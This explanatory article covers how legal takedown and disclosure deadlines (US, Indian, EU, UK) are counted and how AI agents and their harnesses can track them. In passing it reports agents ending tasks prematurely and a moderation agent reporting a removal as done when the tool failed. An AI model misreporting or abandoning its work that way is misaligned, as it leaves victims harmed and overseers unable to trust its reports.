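# Legal deadlines and AI agents: how automated compliance and moderation systems should track and prioritise timed duties

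## What a legal deadline consists of and what an AI agent needs to meet one

A legal deadline requires someone to do a particular thing within hours or days of an event, or to avoid doing it for a period of time, and the law imposes a consequence if they fail to comply. People have long tracked these duties with calendars and ticketing software. AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps by calling software tools, can now do part of this work.

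Suppose that at 9:40 p.m. on a Friday, a woman in New York asks a social media platform to take down an intimate photograph that someone else posted without her consent. The platform's moderation agent receives the request, and the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires the platform to remove the picture within 48 hours. The staff who settle doubtful cases return on Monday morning, after the deadline has passed.

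### The parts of a timed duty

A legal period runs from an event called the trigger. For the photograph, the trigger is the platform's receipt of a valid request. To be valid, the request must be in writing and include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, and contact details. A message without a signature probably doesn't start the 48 hours. If the woman supplies the signature on Saturday morning, the natural reading is that they run from then. An agent therefore has to judge whether the trigger has occurred before it can calculate the deadline, and if it judges wrongly, the deadline will be wrong too.

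The next part of a deadline is the period, often called the takedown window in content removal. Working out when a period ends requires a counting rule for such things as weekends, holidays and part-hours, and these rules differ. Counted as plain elapsed time, the woman's 48 hours end at 9:40 p.m. on Sunday. Rule 6 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in U.S. federal courts, also starts the count at once and includes every weekend hour, but it extends a period that would end on a weekend or legal holiday to the same time on the next ordinary day, here Monday at 9:40 p.m. The European Union's general rule, in the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), leaves out the hour in which the event happens, so the count would run from 10 p.m. on Friday to 10 p.m. on Sunday. If a period in days would end on a non-working day,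 that regulation extends it to the next working day, but it does not do this for periods in hours. The same article also requires any period of "two days or more" to include at least two working days, and its wording does not settle whether this covers a period of 48 hours. If it does, the end moves into the following week.

The New York platform should treat Sunday as its deadline, because the Act's removal paragraph has no weekend rule. Rule 6 applies to any statute without its own method of computing time, so a lawyer could argue that it gives the platform an extra day. But it is a rule of court procedure, and it is unclear whether it covers a duty that a platform performs outside any lawsuit. A platform that took the extra day would risk a penalty if that argument failed. Clock changes can also shift a deadline. The official notes to Rule 6 give the example of a 72-hour period that starts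 at 10:23 a.m. on Friday, November 2, 2007 and ends at 9:23 a.m. on the Monday, because the clocks went back in between. Software that added three days to the date would be an hour late.

Some laws also allow a suspension, a recognised pause in a running period. With a trigger at time *t*, a period *P* and pauses that add up to *S*, the end time is

*D* = *R*(*t* + *P* + *S*),

where *R* stands for whatever adjustment the counting rule makes for first hours, weekends and holidays. The awkward term is *S*, since nobody knows it at the start: a pause may still come, and until then *D* is provisional. The removal paragraph of the TAKE IT DOWN Act provides for no pause, so a backlog or an outage at the platform leaves *D* where it was.

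Discharge is the act or result that satisfies the duty. Here, the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The platform can confirm the removal by checking its own systems, but to prove reasonable efforts it needs a record of what it searched and how. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces this part of the Act, advises platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance. Its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving each request a confirmation number and sending status updates to the person who made it.

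The last part of a deadline is the consequence of missing it. FTC guidance puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation, and the woman is also harmed for every hour that the picture stays up. Under Rule 6, a federal court may forgive many late filings if the party shows "excusable neglect", but for a few, such as a motion for a new trial, it must not extend the time at all. An agent that labels both kinds simply "overdue" loses information that it will need when two deadlines conflict.

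### Bans with an end date, and limits without a number

The woman's request creates a duty to act by a certain time, but other timed duties forbid an act during a period. For instance, a country may impose a blackout period around an election, during which certain publishing or advertising is unlawful. An agent that does nothing all weekend breaches the duty to remove the photograph but complies with the advertising ban. The platform can stop tracking the removal duty once it removes the photograph, but it must track a blackout until the period ends, because a single post at any point breaches it. A reminder shortly before the end is therefore useless for a ban. The software needs to run a check before every action that the ban might cover, including the release of a post that someone queued a week before.

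Some periods are counted backwards from an event, such as a blackout before a vote or a notice due some days before a hearing. The notes to Rule 6 give examples of counting forwards and backwards. If a filing is due 30 days after an event and the thirtieth day is Saturday, September 1, 2007, the deadline moves forward to Tuesday, September 4, because Monday is Labor Day. When a party must instead file at least 21 days ahead of an event, and counting back lands on that same Saturday, the deadline moves back to Friday, August 31. The EU regulation does not apply its weekend adjustment to periods that run backwards.

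Laws also differ in how precisely they state the time limit. They may set a fixed limit, such as "48 hours", or an open standard, such as "without undue delay", and they often combine the two. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires removal "as soon as possible, but not later than 48 hours" after receipt. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the authority "without undue delay" and, "where feasible", within 72 hours of learning of it, according to a summary on the legal news service JD Supra.

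Software can easily mishandle this combination. A scheduler that stores only the fixed limit will treat removal in hour 47 as on time. But if the agent could have removed the photograph on Friday night, the platform has quite possibly breached the Act despite meeting the 48-hour limit. "Where feasible" has the opposite effect, because a report made after hour 72 can still be lawful. A program cannot compute "as soon as possible" from a timestamp, but it can start at once and log the reason for each delay so that a person can defend the delay later.

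### What an agent is, and why it has no clock

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act. The harness is the software that calls the model, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and decides when to stop. On Friday night the harness would put the woman's request into the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on at that moment. The model would write a call to a tool that fetches the photograph, and the harness would run the call and add the result to the context. This loop would repeat until the model wrote a removal call or passed the case to a person.

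Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes the harness from the environment, which is the files, databases and websites on which the agent acts. Liu also lists failures that persisted as models grew stronger, including forgotten state, repeated actions after an interruption, and premature completion of a task. Forgotten state or premature completion could easily cause an agent to miss the woman's deadline. Liu concludes that anyone assessing a deployed agent should assess the model and harness together, and the AI company Anthropic takes the same view in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. This is particularly important for deadlines because any clock an agent has comes from the harness.

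A language model has no built-in way to track elapsed time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models misjudged the length of their own tasks several-fold. It attributes the problem to their input, which consists of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and does not include elapsed time. The same 200 tokens of computer code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 8 through a provider's online interface and 20 on consumer hardware, and the model can't tell which from the text. The model also does not run between calls. Whether a moderator answers the agent's question after five minutes or on Monday, the answer appears directly after the question in the context. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) found that agents by default proceed as though nothing had changed between messages.

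The model can still get the time, but somebody has to build a way to supply it. The crudest way is to put a date in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Claude's web and mobile apps do this for every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, but those prompts do not apply to the programming interface that a developer would use to build a moderation agent. A date is also too coarse for a 48-hour limit, and it becomes outdated in a conversation that spans a weekend. Cheng and colleagues had the host system write the time at the start of each message or, in a variant, calculate the elapsed time and give that to the model. Such stamps arrive only with messages, so the model gets none over a weekend without messages. A tool that reads the clock has a similar weakness, because it only helps if the model is running and calls it.

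An agent can read a deadline rule correctly and still get the date wrong because of time zones. When it is 9:40 p.m. on Friday in New York, it is already Saturday in Coordinated Universal Time, which many servers use for their logs. An agent given only the server's date would put the trigger on Saturday instead of Friday.

### What happens to the duty when the session ends

Suppose the agent cannot tell whether the photograph falls under the Act, so it refers the case to a human reviewer and sets a reminder for noon on Sunday. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes how such reminders work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Session-based tasks fire only while the program is running and idle. If someone closes the session on Saturday, the reminder does not fire, but the legal period keeps running. If someone reopens the session on Monday, the program restores recurring tasks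 that are less than seven days old, but not one-time reminders whose time has passed. Recurring checks may also run up to 30 minutes late. This behaviour is reasonable in a tool for programmers who are watching a build, and Anthropic directs users with longer-lived needs to scheduling that runs in the cloud.

The record can disappear along with the reminder. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept the harness, the agent's workspace and the session log in one container, an isolated software environment, so a container failure destroyed the session. The engineers then moved the log outside the container, where a new harness can fetch it and resume from the last event. Long tasks carry a similar but less noticeable risk. When a conversation outgrows the context, the harness may replace older messages with a summary, and if the summary omits "Friday, 9:40 p.m.",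 the agent no longer has the trigger time.

A duty register protects against both losses. It is a record, kept outside the model, of each timed duty's trigger, end time and state. It needs a timer that runs independently of any session, because the register has no effect until a program reads it.

### Four abilities that can fail separately

To meet the Sunday deadline, the agent has to work out when it expires, which includes judging whether the request is valid and picking the right counting rule. It has to notice time passing, so that it returns to the case on Sunday without a prompt. It also has to choose what to do first when the photograph is one of several hundred open requests. The useful measure for that choice is slack, the time left before the deadline minus the time the remaining work needs. At 3:40 p.m. on Sunday six hours remain, but if human review takes five of them, the slack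 is one hour.

The agent also has to confirm that it fulfilled the duty. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its work by saying the flight is booked, although success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a moderation agent may report that it removed a post when the removal tool returned an error, hid the post but left the image file reachable at its own address, or missed a known copy under another account.

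Ordinary software can do much of this work. A calendar library can do the date arithmetic, a timer can track the time, a sorting rule can rank the queue, and a database query can check the result. The model may still have to make the judgments these programs depend on, such as whether a request is valid or two images match. Tests differ in how much of the job they leave to the model, and a high score on computing a date from clean facts is weak evidence that the same agent would check the time while working through a live queue.

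The evidence on these abilities comes from legal texts, scheduling theory and experiments. Legal texts define what counts as on time, with gaps such as the EU's two-working-days provision, but do not record whether anyone complies. Scheduling theory can prove that a particular order of work meets every deadline if any order can, but the proof relies on assumptions, such as known task lengths, that may not hold in a real queue. Experiments can isolate one ability, but their results become outdated as models change. For example, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 ending tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit and built a remedy into the harness, but then did not find the behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5.

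Field records show what happened to real requests under real load. They usually cover a company's staff and software together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a late removal. Tests of monitors (programs that check an agent's recorded actions against stated rules) show whether a monitor catches a breach that appears in the log. Missed deadlines are hard for monitors to catch, because an agent that never acted on the woman's request may have left no entry to check.

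## Takedown laws and the hours they allow

The 48 hours in the New York example are long by the standards of 2026. In India a platform has two hours to remove the same photograph, and a 2021 EU regulation on terrorist content gives a hosting company one hour after a national authority orders a removal. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content of every kind, sets no fixed number of hours. A program can easily store these time limits, but it must also handle differences in who can trigger a deadline, what must be received before it starts to run and whether anything can stop it.

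| Law | Trigger | Takedown window | Discharge | Suspension | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Valid request from the person shown or their representative | As soon as possible, at most 48 hours | Removal, plus reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | None | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| India's IT Rules, official orders | Court or government order | 3 hours | Removal or disabled access | None | Loss of immunity for users' posts |
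| India's IT Rules, intimate images | Complaint by or for the person shown | 2 hours | Removal or disabled access | None | Loss of immunity for users' posts |
| EU terrorist content regulation | Removal order from a national authority | As soon as possible, at most 1 hour | Removal, or disabled access across the EU | Yes, for defective orders and for obstacles outside the provider's control | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover for systematic or persistent failure |
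| EU Digital Services Act | Notice that makes the illegality clear without detailed legal examination | No number | A timely decision, and removal if the content is illegal | Not applicable | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### What makes a US request valid

*TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm ZwillGen, points out that the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not define a "valid" removal request. On a procedural reading, a request is valid once it contains the four items the Act requires, from the signature to the contact details, which software could probably check. The platform must then remove the picture whether or not it has verified the claim. On a substantive reading, the request is valid only if the picture is a nonconsensual intimate image, so somebody has to assess it before the platform has a duty to remove it.

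The wording gives some support to each reading. The U.S. Congress listed the four items under the heading "Requirements" and did not expressly require platforms to investigate. Yet it also asked requesters to include any information that would help the platform determine lack of consent, which seems pointless if the platform never has to determine anything. ZwillGen finds a similar hint in the Act's protection for good-faith removal, which shields a platform from claims over a mistaken removal only if it acted on "facts or circumstances" that made unlawful publication "apparent". A platform that removes pictures just because the forms are complete could meet every deadline and still lose the protection.

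An agent can avoid choosing between the readings by using the procedural deadline and doing the substantive check within those 48 hours. The platform is then on time under either reading, though it will have started earlier than the substantive one requires.

The 48 hours run from a request made "using the process" that the platform has set up, so a message to a general support address may not start them. A platform would be unwise to rely on this, because it must also give clear and conspicuous notice of the process and would have little ground to object to a misdirected request if its form was hidden. FTC guidance suggests letting people file a request directly from the photo and without an account.

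It is not always clear whether the Act applies to a particular service or image. It covers services that "primarily" provide a forum for user-generated content, and ZwillGen thinks this could include collaboration tools and community forums as well as social media. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) adds that a court might not treat an image sent to one person in a direct message as "published". It also notes that the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal provisions separately name "digital forgeries", meaning images made or altered with software. A court could therefore conclude that platforms need not remove forgeries, although the Act defines a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. FTC guidance treats both messaging services and forgeries as covered, and an agent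 should do the same because the FTC enforces the removal provisions.

### An incomplete request that the sender later completes

Suppose the woman's message at 9:40 p.m. on Friday contains a signature, a good-faith statement and a phone number, but names only the account that posted the photograph. At 8:15 a.m. on Saturday she sends a link to the post. The Act requires "information reasonably sufficient" to locate the image. If Friday's message did not meet that requirement, the platform first received a valid request on Saturday, and the deadline is 8:15 a.m. on Monday.

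Whether Friday's message was sufficient depends on how many pictures the account holds. If it holds six, an agent could open them all in a minute, so the message was probably sufficient and the window closes at 9:40 p.m. on Sunday. If it holds 4,000, Monday is the better starting point for the window. An account with 150 pictures is hard to judge because the Act gives no test.

The Act also does not require the platform to tell her what is missing, and it does not specify whether sending the link completes her first request or makes a new one. But a platform that noticed on Friday that the link was missing and did not ask for it until Sunday would struggle to show that it had acted "as soon as possible".

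The woman will probably count from Friday in any case. An FTC consumer page tells people that platforms must remove images "within 48 hours of your request" and omits the word "valid". The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites people to report a platform that has not removed the image or responded after 48 hours. Her complaint could reach the FTC on Sunday night, while the platform still believes it has until Monday morning.

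The sensible course is to ask for the link on Friday night, record both possible triggers in the duty register and work to the earlier deadline. The platform loses at most 10 hours and 35 minutes of slack by doing this.

Suppose the man who posted the photograph writes on Saturday afternoon that she agreed to it. His message doesn't extend the deadline on either the procedural or the substantive reading, because the Act allows no suspension. On the substantive reading, however, the platform has to decide whom to believe within that time.

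### Copies and records

According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, the platform has the same 48 hours to search for copies as to remove the original, and the woman does not have to report them. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that nobody knows exactly what "reasonable efforts" to find copies means.

Platforms usually look for copies by hashing, which turns a file into a short code that software can compare. An ordinary cryptographic hash matches only files that are identical byte for byte, so it misses a copy re-saved in another format. Perceptual hashing compares how pictures look and can also catch altered copies. Orrick advises platforms to consider whether their tools, including perceptual hashing, are reasonably sufficient. A cropped version is arguably not "identical", so the Act may not require the platform to search for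 it. A re-saved version is harder to exclude, so relying on exact matches alone would be risky. Perceptual matches can be wrong, so an agent that uses them needs to send any match below a set threshold to a person.

The word "known" is odd here, because a platform does not need to search for copies it already knows about. The FTC's version of the duty is to "find and remove" copies. The removal paragraph does not expressly require platforms to block later uploads of the same picture, but the FTC suggests that they consider it. It also suggests sharing hashes with StopNCII.org, which serves adults, or with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children if the picture shows a minor. An agent should store such blocking as a separate task so that the original duty can be closed.

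The FTC recommends a report number so that the requester, the platform and law enforcement can confirm that they are discussing the same image. It also wants platforms to tell requesters whether they removed the content and, if not, why. Orrick suggests also notifying the person who posted the picture and keeping a record of the search for duplicates. Explaining a refusal does not discharge the duty if the request was valid, but it lets the requester supply what was missing while there is still time.

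### The penalty and the first months of enforcement

The Act does not specify whether five surviving copies count as one violation or five. CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* reports that penalties could add up quickly for a business that leaves several copies online. Ten copies would come to $530,880 if each counted separately. The older FTC Act, which supplies the penalty, also treats each day of a continuing breach of a rule as a separate violation, so the penalty for a late removal can grow daily. The TAKE IT DOWN Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform that removed a picture in hour 49 after a documented outage could argue that it had reasonably complied, but an agent shouldn't rely on that argument.

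According to Orrick, the FTC wrote to at least 15 large companies on May 11, 2026, to remind them of the coming duty. The FTC names Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, TikTok and X among them. It began enforcement on May 19 and opened a complaints website the same day. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that on May 20 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, which use software to remove the clothes from pictures of people. The FTC told these sites that they appeared to offer no way to request removal and asked them to contact it within 48 hours to discuss a compliance plan. It added that the letter was not a formal determination of a violation. It published a guide to reporting a platform on September 23.

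The harsher consequences came under the Act's criminal provisions, which apply to the people who publish the images. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the law, celebrates the seizure of two domains that distributed AI-generated sexual images. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a 15-year sentence for a man whose crimes included real and AI-generated explicit images and threats of violence. None of these steps penalised a platform for a late removal, so they do not help determine when a request becomes valid.

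A penalty case might be decided on other grounds. The Congressional Research Service expects that a platform could invoke Section 230, the US law that protects online services from many claims over their users' posts. The FTC might reply that the new Act overrides it. A platform could also argue that the removal duty violates the First Amendment. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, but those laws mostly lacked a notice-and-removal duty, so the rulings are limited evidence that the new Act's duty is constitutional.

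### Two and three hours in India

India's amendments took effect on February 20, 2026, ten days after the government published them, according to Bar and Bench (2026). US platforms, by contrast, had a year to prepare. Platforms in India must now remove content within three hours if a court or the government declares it illegal, and within two hours if it is particularly sensitive material such as nonconsensual nudity or deepfakes, LawChakra (2026) reports. The earlier limits were 36 and 24 hours. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that the amendments shortened the time for handling complaints and require labels on synthetic material.

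A complaint about an intimate image is harder to judge than an official order, yet the platform has an hour less to act on it. With an official order, somebody else has already decided that the content is illegal, so an agent has to check only that the order is genuine and find the post. With a complaint, the platform itself must decide whether it is well founded. If the woman lived in Mumbai and complained at 9:40 p.m. on Friday, the platform would have until 11:40 p.m. An agent that collected new complaints once an hour might not start until half that time had passed, and a reviewer who came back on Monday would be too late. The platform needs either staff on duty at all hours or an agent with authority to hide the picture on its own.

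The consequence of missing a deadline is also harder to program. A platform that breaks the rules risks losing its immunity from liability for what users post, and how much that matters depends on who sues or prosecutes and over what. A scheduler therefore has no fixed sum per picture to compare with $53,088.

The three-hour rule applies widely because Indian authorities can order removal under any of the country's laws, including those on national security and public order, as the German broadcaster DW notes. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected a challenge by X to Sahyog, the government portal through which officials send removal demands, and X said it would appeal. That ruling predates the three-hour limit and concerned the officials' power to make the demands. If a higher court struck down that power, those demands would no longer trigger the deadline. However, a pending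 challenge does not pause a deadline unless a court suspends the rule.

A rule's text can change after the rule takes effect. Six days after the amendments took effect, India's information technology ministry (MeitY) corrected the notification in its *Corrigenda* (2026). A duty register should therefore record which version of a rule was used to calculate each deadline.

### One hour in the EU, with a way to stop the clock

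The EU's terrorist content regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/784, has the shortest deadline of the laws discussed here and the most developed provisions for handling problems. A national authority sends a removal order with reasons, the exact web address where possible, and a time stamp. The provider must remove the content, or disable access to it throughout the EU, as soon as possible and within one hour of receiving the order. Except in an emergency, the authority must explain the procedure and deadlines to a provider at least 12 hours before sending that provider its first order.

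If a provider must act within one hour of receiving an order, an order that arrives at 2:10 p.m. most naturally expires at 3:10 p.m. The EU's general counting rule leaves out the hour in which the event happens, so it would move the deadline to 4 p.m. if it applied. A provider would be rash to rely on the later deadline when the instruction is to act within one hour of receipt.

If the order contains a manifest error or too little information to carry it out, the provider must tell the authority without undue delay and ask for clarification. The hour starts when the clarification arrives. A similar rule applies when *force majeure* (events outside the provider's control) or another genuine impossibility prevents compliance, including technical or operational reasons that the provider can objectively justify. The hour then starts when the obstacle ends. A wrong web address would probably qualify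 as a manifest error, but an argument that the video is satire would not. A regional power failure might count as an obstacle. Having no staff on duty on a Saturday should not, because the provider chose its own staffing.

An agent that handles these orders needs a separate "clarification requested" state, and it must send the request, because silence may not extend the deadline. Erasing the only copy of the content within the hour would meet the removal deadline but breach the regulation, which requires providers to keep removed terrorist content for six months for possible appeals and investigations. Providers must also report the time of removal to the authority.

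### The Digital Services Act and the UK's 48 hours

The DSA instead requires hosting services to handle notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". Once they know of illegal content, they must act "expeditiously" to keep their protection from liability. A notice counts as knowledge if a diligent provider could see from it that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. For an agent, the same kind of notice can therefore start the duty to act expeditiously when the illegality is obvious, but not when it is difficult to determine.

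Trusted flaggers are organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise in detecting illegal content. Platforms must give their notices priority and decide on them without undue delay. This rule gives the agent an order of work but no fixed deadline, so the platform must set its own internal target if it wants an alarm. The DSA also requires online platforms other than small ones to let users complain about removals for at least six months, and platforms may not decide those complaints solely by automated means.

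In February 2026 the UK government announced that it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to make platforms remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. British duties of this kind often take effect after the law that creates them is passed, so an agent should take the start date from the commencement provisions, not from the announcement or the bill's passage.

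### Do short windows make platforms remove too much?

Victims' advocates have a strong argument for fast removal because the harm from delay can be permanent. Intimate images "can spread quickly and cause real and lasting harm", in the FTC's words, and a platform can delete only the copies on its own service. Once other people have saved an image and posted it elsewhere, removing the original cannot undo the harm that an earlier removal would have prevented. The platform can, however, restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake. If only the harm from delay is permanent, it makes sense to remove the image first and investigate afterwards. How fast images spread in practice and how often platforms make mistaken removals are separate questions that need to be measured.

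According to the Congressional Research Service, critics complain that the US Act gives users no way to challenge a platform's good-faith decision to take down a lawful image. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship", while accepting that the images it covers cause serious harm. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CyberScoop that any lawyer who had to weigh one post against a $53,000 fine would advise removal. Even if a platform thinks there is only a 1% chance that a reported picture is covered, the expected penalty for leaving it up is about $530, far more than an ordinary post is worth to the company. The Act has no matching penalty for wrongful removals or false requests, so people could exploit it to suppress lawful pictures, as they have done with US copyright notices.

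Advocates can answer that the Act covers a narrow class of pictures, requires a signed statement and protects platforms that remove posts by mistake only when unlawful publication was apparent. The narrow scope is a good argument, since few people need to post someone else's intimate photograph to take part in public debate. The signature is a weaker safeguard, because someone acting in bad faith can sign too. The limit on that protection helps only users who have a legal claim against the platform for removing their post, and many will not have one.

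Branum's argument is more about the one-sided penalty than the number of hours. Doubling the window to 96 hours would not change the $530 in any case that the platform still could not verify. The DSA's complaint system and its requirement that platforms suspend people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices are some ways to balance the incentives. Time matters more when the limit is two or three hours, because even a conscientious platform may be unable to check anything. The case for such a short limit is strongest for intimate images and much weaker for India's official orders, which can concern political speech that loses its value if it is restored a week later.

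A platform can ease the conflict by hiding a reported picture at once and having a person decide before the deadline whether to restore it. The US Act's good-faith protection covers disabling access as well as removal. But the duty is to "remove", so hiding the picture may not satisfy it if the request is valid. The agent therefore has to keep the deadline open until the person decides.

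## Disclosure laws and when their clocks start

A takedown period usually starts when a message arrives, which a server can log to the minute. Disclosure laws require an organisation to report a data breach, a cyberattack or a dangerous failure of an AI system. Their deadlines are harder to track automatically because the clock starts when the organisation learns of the event or reaches a conclusion about it. An agent can find a log entry showing that someone copied a customer file and still be unable to tell whether the clock has started.

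### When an organisation becomes "aware" of a breach

The GDPR's 72-hour clock starts when the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, becomes aware of a breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains what "aware" means in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A controller is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data.

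It is sometimes obvious when a company becomes aware of a breach. A company that loses a USB stick of unencrypted customer data is aware when it realises the stick is gone, even if it never learns whether anyone read the files, because losing the data is itself a breach. A suspected network break-in is less clear. The company may investigate briefly, and regulators may not regard it as aware while it does so. But it must start investigating as soon as possible, and the EDPB expects the first checks to be short except in exceptional cases. If the company ignores an alert and a breach did occur, the delay could count as a failure to notify.

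A duty register therefore needs to record both the time of the first alert and the time of reasonable certainty. The 72 hours run from reasonable certainty, but a regulator would need the time of the first alert to judge whether the company investigated promptly.

The duty to notify doesn't apply if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The EDPB expects the controller to assess that risk during the 72 hours, so a system should start the clock without waiting for the assessment to finish. The clock will sometimes run when no notification turns out to be required, which does no harm.

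A duty can also arise after the company has closed the case. Losing a securely encrypted phone usually requires no notice if the company still has the key and another copy of the data. If the company later finds that someone has obtained the key, it may have to notify. The natural reading is that a new period runs from that discovery, so an entry marked "no notice needed" should record what would reopen the case.

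Many companies also store personal data with a supplier. The GDPR calls the company the controller and the supplier the processor. The processor must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay", with no limit in hours, and does not have to assess the risk first. The EDPB says that, in principle, the controller becomes aware of the breach when the processor informs it. One break-in at a payroll provider can therefore start a separate clock for each of its clients.

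### Reporting in parts and reporting late

A notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, and give a contact point. A company rarely knows all of this within three days. Article 33(4) of the GDPR lets it provide the information in phases "without undue further delay", and the EDPB accepts approximate numbers of people and records. The EDPB recommends that the company tell the authority in its first notice that more information will follow. The company and the authority should then agree on how and when the company will provide it.

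When the first form is sent, an agent should therefore close one entry in the register and open another. The second entry has no fixed number of hours unless the authority sets one. Phased notice can also make a full queue easier to manage.

A company faces no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, but failing to report a real one can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The EDPB gives the example of a company that reports a lost USB stick, finds it misfiled in its own offices and asks to amend the notice. A breach-reporting agent that errs on the side of acting therefore mostly takes up the regulator's time, whereas a takedown agent that does so may remove someone's lawful picture.

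A notice sent after 72 hours must include the reasons for the delay. The EDPB accepts that a company that finds several breaches in quick succession may report them late in a single "bundled" notice if they affected the same type of data in the same way. It warns against doing this routinely.

### A breach discovered at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday

Suppose the security manager of a hotel chain in Munich confirms at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday that an intruder has copied guest records. The EDPB refers controllers to Regulation 1182/71, the general EU rule for counting time limits, which excludes the hour in which the event occurs but includes weekends. The 72-hour notification period therefore runs from 6 p.m. on Friday to 6 p.m. on Monday.

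The regulation's two-working-days provision, Article 3(5), makes that end time doubtful, because the hotel's 72 hours contain only six hours of Friday and eighteen of Monday. The deadline depends on how one reads that provision:

| Reading of Article 3(5) | Deadline |
|---|---|
| It does not cover periods in hours | Monday, 6 p.m. |
| It covers them, and part of a working day counts as a working day | Monday, 6 p.m. |
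| It covers them, and the period must contain 48 hours of working days | Tuesday, 6 p.m. |
| It covers them, and the period must contain two whole working days | Tuesday, midnight |

The best textual argument for the later deadlines is that Article 3(4) expressly excludes periods in hours from its weekend extension, while Article 3(5), directly below it, contains no such exclusion. But the regulation elsewhere distinguishes periods expressed in hours from periods expressed in days, and Article 3(5) refers to days. The GDPR's use of 72 hours instead of three days also suggests that its drafters wanted the clock to run through weekends. Article 5 of the regulation disapplies Article 3(5) when an EU act requires an action "at a specified moment", and a lawyer could argue over whether the end of the seventy-second hour is such a moment.

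The hotel should aim for 5:30 p.m. on Monday, which is on time under every reading, and use the argument for a Tuesday deadline only in its explanation if something goes wrong.

Public holidays widen the gap. If the manager confirmed the breach at 5:30 p.m. on the Thursday before Easter, the 72 hours would end at 6 p.m. on Easter Sunday. On the most generous reading, the hotel would have until midnight on Wednesday, because Good Friday and Easter Monday are holidays in Germany. In Italy, where Good Friday is an ordinary working day, the deadline on the same reading would be midnight on Tuesday. The regulation uses the holidays of the member state "in which action is to be taken", so the register should record which country's authority will receive the notice. For a breach that affects several countries, that is normally the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment.

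### The proposal to allow 96 hours

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the period from 72 to 96 hours and to require notice only of more serious breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The proposal is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, a compromise text from May appears to restore 72 hours (Council of the EU, 2026). The position the governments agreed on October 21 returns to 96 hours and limits the duty to breaches likely to create a high risk for the people affected, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*.

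None of these changes is law yet. Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) and Cornelißen report that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The institutions will then negotiate. An agent should keep using the 72-hour deadline and the lower risk threshold until those negotiations finish and the new rules apply.

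The longer period would move the Munich deadline to 6 p.m. on Tuesday. It would also nearly remove the doubt about working days, because all of Monday would fall within the period and even the most generous reading would add only six hours. The higher threshold would make an agent's job harder, though. A company can now report almost every breach, so software has few fine judgements to make, but under the proposal someone would have to separate high risks from ordinary ones. Under the May text, the EDPB would publish lists of circumstances that do and do not create a high risk, and an agent could settle some cases by checking them. Companies would still have to document the breaches they did not report.

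### Four business days from a decision

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a cyber-incident rule in 2023 with a different kind of trigger. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company can therefore know every technical fact about an attack before the four days begin, if it has not yet decided whether the attack is material.

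A company could put off the deadline indefinitely by never deciding whether an incident is material, so the SEC requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. When it adopted the rule, the SEC gave the example of a board committee that delays unreasonably by deliberately meeting later than usual. A company also can't wait to finish its investigation if it already knows enough to conclude that the incident is material. The standard sets no fixed time limit, but it governs when the four-day clock must start, so a scheduler that tracks only the four days will miss the earlier duty to decide.

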